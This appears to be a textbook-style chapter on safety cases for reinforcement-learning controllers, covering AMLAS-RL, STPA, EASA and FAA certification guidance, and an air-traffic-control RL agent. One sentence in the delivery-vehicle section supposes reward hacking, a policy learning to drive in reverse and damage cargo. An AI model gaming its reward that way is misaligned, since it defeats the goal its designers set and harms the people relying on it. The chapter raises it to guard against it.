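Tests, proofs, shields and monitors each support a different kind of claim. To put a learned policy into service, engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They break the overall claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a particular piece of evidence to support it. A safety case for the gearbox might include these claims:

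| Claim | Evidence | What also has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never shifts down in first gear | A proof about the frozen network | The car runs the same network that engineers verified |
| The engine never exceeds 6,000 rpm | A monitor with a backup controller | The rev counter is accurate to within 5% |
| The car loses drive at most once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of testing without a failure | Customers drive in the same conditions as the testers |
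| The simulator predicts engine speed to within 100 rpm | Measurements on a real car | The measurements cover the conditions in the simulated tests |

The safety case has to support the last column too. If the rev counter can be wrong by 10%, the first claim still holds, but the monitor may no longer protect the engine.

Safety cases come from conventional engineering, but AI companies have taken up the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for the training runs that produce the most capable AI models.

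### A safety case for a delivery vehicle

AMLAS, a process developed at the University of York, guides engineers through building a safety case for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to RL as AMLAS-RL and demonstrates it on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones, all in random positions.

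The process has six stages. In the first, engineers study the vehicle and its surroundings and decide what the controller has to achieve, whatever technology it uses. Imrie and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, after 250 steps, in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

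No regulator would accept a vehicle that crashes in one mission out of ten, but the numbers only illustrate the process.

In the second stage, engineers translate these into requirements for the learned component. For a network that recognises pedestrians, they might limit how many it misses. Requirements for an RL policy are harder to write because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. A left turn may be harmless now and lead to a collision ten steps later, so the requirements have to cover whole sequences of actions. The policy in the example controls the vehicle completely, so the three requirements apply to it unchanged.

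AMLAS-RL makes its biggest changes to the third stage, which deals with data. In supervised learning, engineers check whether the dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. An RL agent generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues apply the same four tests to the simulator and the training plan. Engineers must show that the simulated sensors match the real ones, that the physics is accurate, that the simulator covers the conditions the vehicle will meet, and that the agent visits important situations often enough.

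They also write two test plans at this stage, one for the developers and one for a separate verification team. The developers cannot see the second plan while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

In the fourth stage, the developers design the reward and train the policy. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They record these choices so that if the agent later exploits the reward, somebody can work out why. The verification team tests the policy in the fifth stage.

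| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification team's tests | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed when the vehicle started in random positions, but missed two of the three requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage. The sixth stage, in which engineers install the policy and test the whole system, remains hypothetical. The engineers would log the sequence of actions before each failure and could respond by adding a post-shield. They would also look for reward hacking, such as a vehicle learning to drive everywhere in reverse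 and damaging its cargo.

The process caught a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The developers' score of 60.2% came from 1,000 trials, and a policy with a true success rate of 58% could plausibly score that high. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because a policy that exactly meets the 60% requirement would score 57.6% or less in about a quarter of 250-trial tests.

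SR2 sets a limit for every mission, but the tests report only an average, which can hide a few missions that ruin the goods.

The model checking also relies on tests, although it looks like a proof. The verification team reduced the vehicle's state to its energy, its distances from the hazards and whether it had crashed or arrived, then estimated the probability of each change from 5,000 runs. The model checker does exact arithmetic on these estimates. The published formulas also mix up the codes for "crashed" and "arrived", so one of them, read literally, requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only if the team checked the intended version, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to catch this kind of mistake.

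So every claim about this vehicle depends on testing in a simulator that Imrie and colleagues assume is perfect. That is reasonable for a demonstration, and they plan to repeat it with a physical robot. The case would be stronger if a shield or a monitor handled the collision requirement, since tests can only estimate how often the policy crashes.

### Finding the hazards

AMLAS-RL starts from requirements, so engineers have to identify the hazards first. One established way to do this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then ask whether each control action could cause a hazard if the controller omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.

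This works well when separate modules plan the route, avoid obstacles and run the motors. A policy trained end to end turns sensor readings directly into commands, so it has no obstacle-avoidance module to examine. RL-STPA, the method Senczyszyn and colleagues used on their simulated delivery drone, divides the mission instead of the controller. They trained one policy for the whole flight, then planned separate tests for three phases: take-off and travel, avoiding obstacles, and landing.

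For the second phase, Senczyszyn and colleagues identified four unsafe actions. The drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is nothing to avoid, react too late, or react too weakly. They attributed most crashes in wind to corrections of the wrong strength. This is more useful to a developer than a success rate alone, because it suggests what to change in training. But they acknowledge that they can find only correlations between conditions and failures, and cannot say why the network responds too weakly.

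Their method also covers noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked field of view, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles. In the case study, they report results only for wind and for different numbers of trees. They still need experts to divide the mission into phases, and they don't claim that the method finds every hazard.

The case study also reaches a conclusion that its own analysis doesn't support. Senczyszyn and colleagues judged the policy safe in light winds, although the drone had come closer to a tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres, which they list as a hazard. STPA is a worst-case method that assumes a hazard will lead to a loss in some circumstances, so the policy had failed by their own rules. A safety case would show the requirement beside the test result, and the engineers would have to change the requirement or improve the result.

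### What Europe's aviation regulator accepts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence it wants for machine learning. It sorts applications into levels. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can make decisions under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention.

EASA published guidance for the first two levels in March 2024, as Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. It covers only an initial set of techniques. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning done before deployment. EASA also excluded components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Each restriction ruled out an RL policy that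 flies an airliner.

The guidance centers on learning assurance, which extends development assurance from the code to the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants have to document where their data came from, test the model on independent data, and quantify how well its performance carries over to new inputs. Applicants also have to show that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft as it did on the training computers.

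On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to RL and Level 3. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August. The paper is not binding, but manufacturers can use it to prepare for what EASA is likely to expect.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA does not expect applicants to verify every behaviour of a learning system. They must define the conditions the system can handle and show that its training data or scenarios were correct, complete and representative of those conditions. This partly replaces tracing code to requirements. An RL agent's training scenarios come from a simulator, so an applicant would presumably have to justify the simulator much as they would a dataset.

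According to the post, EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance by one level if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. An RL policy that prevents more accidents than it causes could qualify, but its maker would first need evidence of how many accidents it causes.

For a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) drew up questions for regulators to ask applicants. The questions cover what the system must not be used for, whether the tests include abnormal and extreme conditions, how the operator will notice if performance declines, and how the applicant selected and labelled its datasets. The question about datasets fits RL poorly because nobody labels the right action in each state. The closest equivalent is the reward, and a regulator would need to ask who designed it and what it leaves out.

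### The separate proposal for binding rules

EASA is writing binding rules through a different process. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms of the rulemaking task, bases this work on Issue 02, the guidance that did not cover RL. AVweb reported in September 2026 that public comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

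Europe's draft guidance therefore covers RL, but its draft rules developed from guidance that did not. In the meantime, a manufacturer can seek approval for a particular AI system under special conditions. EASA has already applied such conditions to some projects, using its first two concept papers.

### The American approach

The FAA and the manufacturer agree case by case on what evidence a proposed system needs, and they record the agreement in an "issue paper". The FAA plans to begin with frozen models, which no longer learn once in service, in uses where mistakes do little harm.

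Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function belongs at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Collins documented the network's design, the conditions for its use, its training data and its test results. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, but did not relax the usual assurance requirements.

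The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe the network as trained by RL, but the project shows that a neural network can fit into existing certification where the stakes are lowest.

The FAA also wants manufacturers to measure the finished model instead of relying mainly on how they developed it. It has proposed six characteristics to measure, including how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its errors are likely to be, and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Engineers can calculate this sensitivity to input changes for an RL policy with the bounding methods that verifiers use. Measuring how closely outputs match the expected ones is a problem, because RL has no expected action to compare with, except in models as small as the blood bank's.

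### Towards common standards

A manufacturer that must satisfy both regulators separately may do much of the work twice. European and American standards bodies are therefore drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the group planned to release it in mid-2026, but only for levels C and D. Its members had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and the FAA thought the draft focused too much on the development process. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports a broader agreement between the two regulators to harmonise how they approve new technology.

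Until such a standard covers levels A and B, a manufacturer may find it easier to verify a monitor and backup under ASTM F3269 than to show that the policy itself is safe.

Road vehicles have a similar gap. Imrie and colleagues say conventional functional-safety standards have not addressed the particular features of machine learning, and cite work by Salay and others on adapting ISO 26262, the main standard for cars. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It has also published a technical report with the IEC, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI across industries. For fully driverless vehicles, the new UN rules also require justification for any simulator used as evidence.

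### An RL agent in the control room

Air traffic control offers a detailed example of what regulators might ask for. In Project Bluebird, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages high-altitude air traffic over the UK, have trained an RL agent to keep aircraft apart. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* sets out what a safety case would need before the agent could advise a controller handling live traffic. The trial it describes is hypothetical, and the agent still runs only in simulation.

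The agent learned with PPO in a simulator built with data from more than 20 million flights. It uses a network with two layers of 64 neurons to recommend turns and altitude changes. It earns rewards for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them close to their planned routes, and not issuing too many instructions.

Before any trial, the agent would take an adapted version of the course that NATS gives its human trainees. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) notes that trainees usually need five months of full-time instruction to pass. NATS instructors write the scenarios, and qualified controllers can watch the agent handle them, intervene, and replay what happened. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), the controllers assess whether aircraft stay far enough apart, how well the agent plans ahead, how smoothly it hands aircraft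 to the next sector, and whether people can follow its decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents the course as a way to compare many kinds of automation on the same terms.

It isn't clear whether the RL agent has passed. The case study says in one place that the agent has completed the assessment, but elsewhere it mentions only rule-based and optimisation-based agents and raises the question of whether the RL agent should take the same test. Even a pass would tell us less about the agent than it would about a human trainee, as the example of the Go program KataGo shows.

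The policy would be frozen during the trial. It would recommend instructions to a human controller, who could accept, change or reject them. Only the controller would give instructions to pilots. A safety officer would watch, and the system would record every recommendation and the controller's response. Monitors would check for unfamiliar traffic and signs that the agent was uncertain, and the controller would work without the agent if necessary.

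One possible warning sign is a sudden drop in the agent's own estimate of future reward. But the reward also depends on keeping aircraft on their routes, so a harmless detour around a storm may lower the estimate too. The team would have to compare the estimate with what actually happens before a controller could rely on it.

The human controller is the main protection against unsafe recommendations, and the case study warns that this protection may weaken as the agent improves. If one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe, a controller who catches 99% of these lets through one in 100,000. After months of good advice, the same controller may pay less attention and catch only 90%, letting through ten times as many. Explanations could help controllers spot bad advice, but they take time to read, and controllers make decisions in seconds. The case study suggests measuring controllers' workload and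 response times with and without explanations.

The safety case would also have to cover the data. The agent trained on complete and accurate information, but live radar has gaps and flight plans can be out of date. The team would need to detect such faults and decide in advance what the agent should do. It would also need to record why it designed the reward as it did, which traffic the simulator included, and which version of the policy was running.

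The UK has no established way to certify an RL agent for this job, and the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on AI is incomplete. The trial is meant to provide evidence for future rules, but its organisers would first have to decide what results would justify starting it, who could stop it, and on what grounds.
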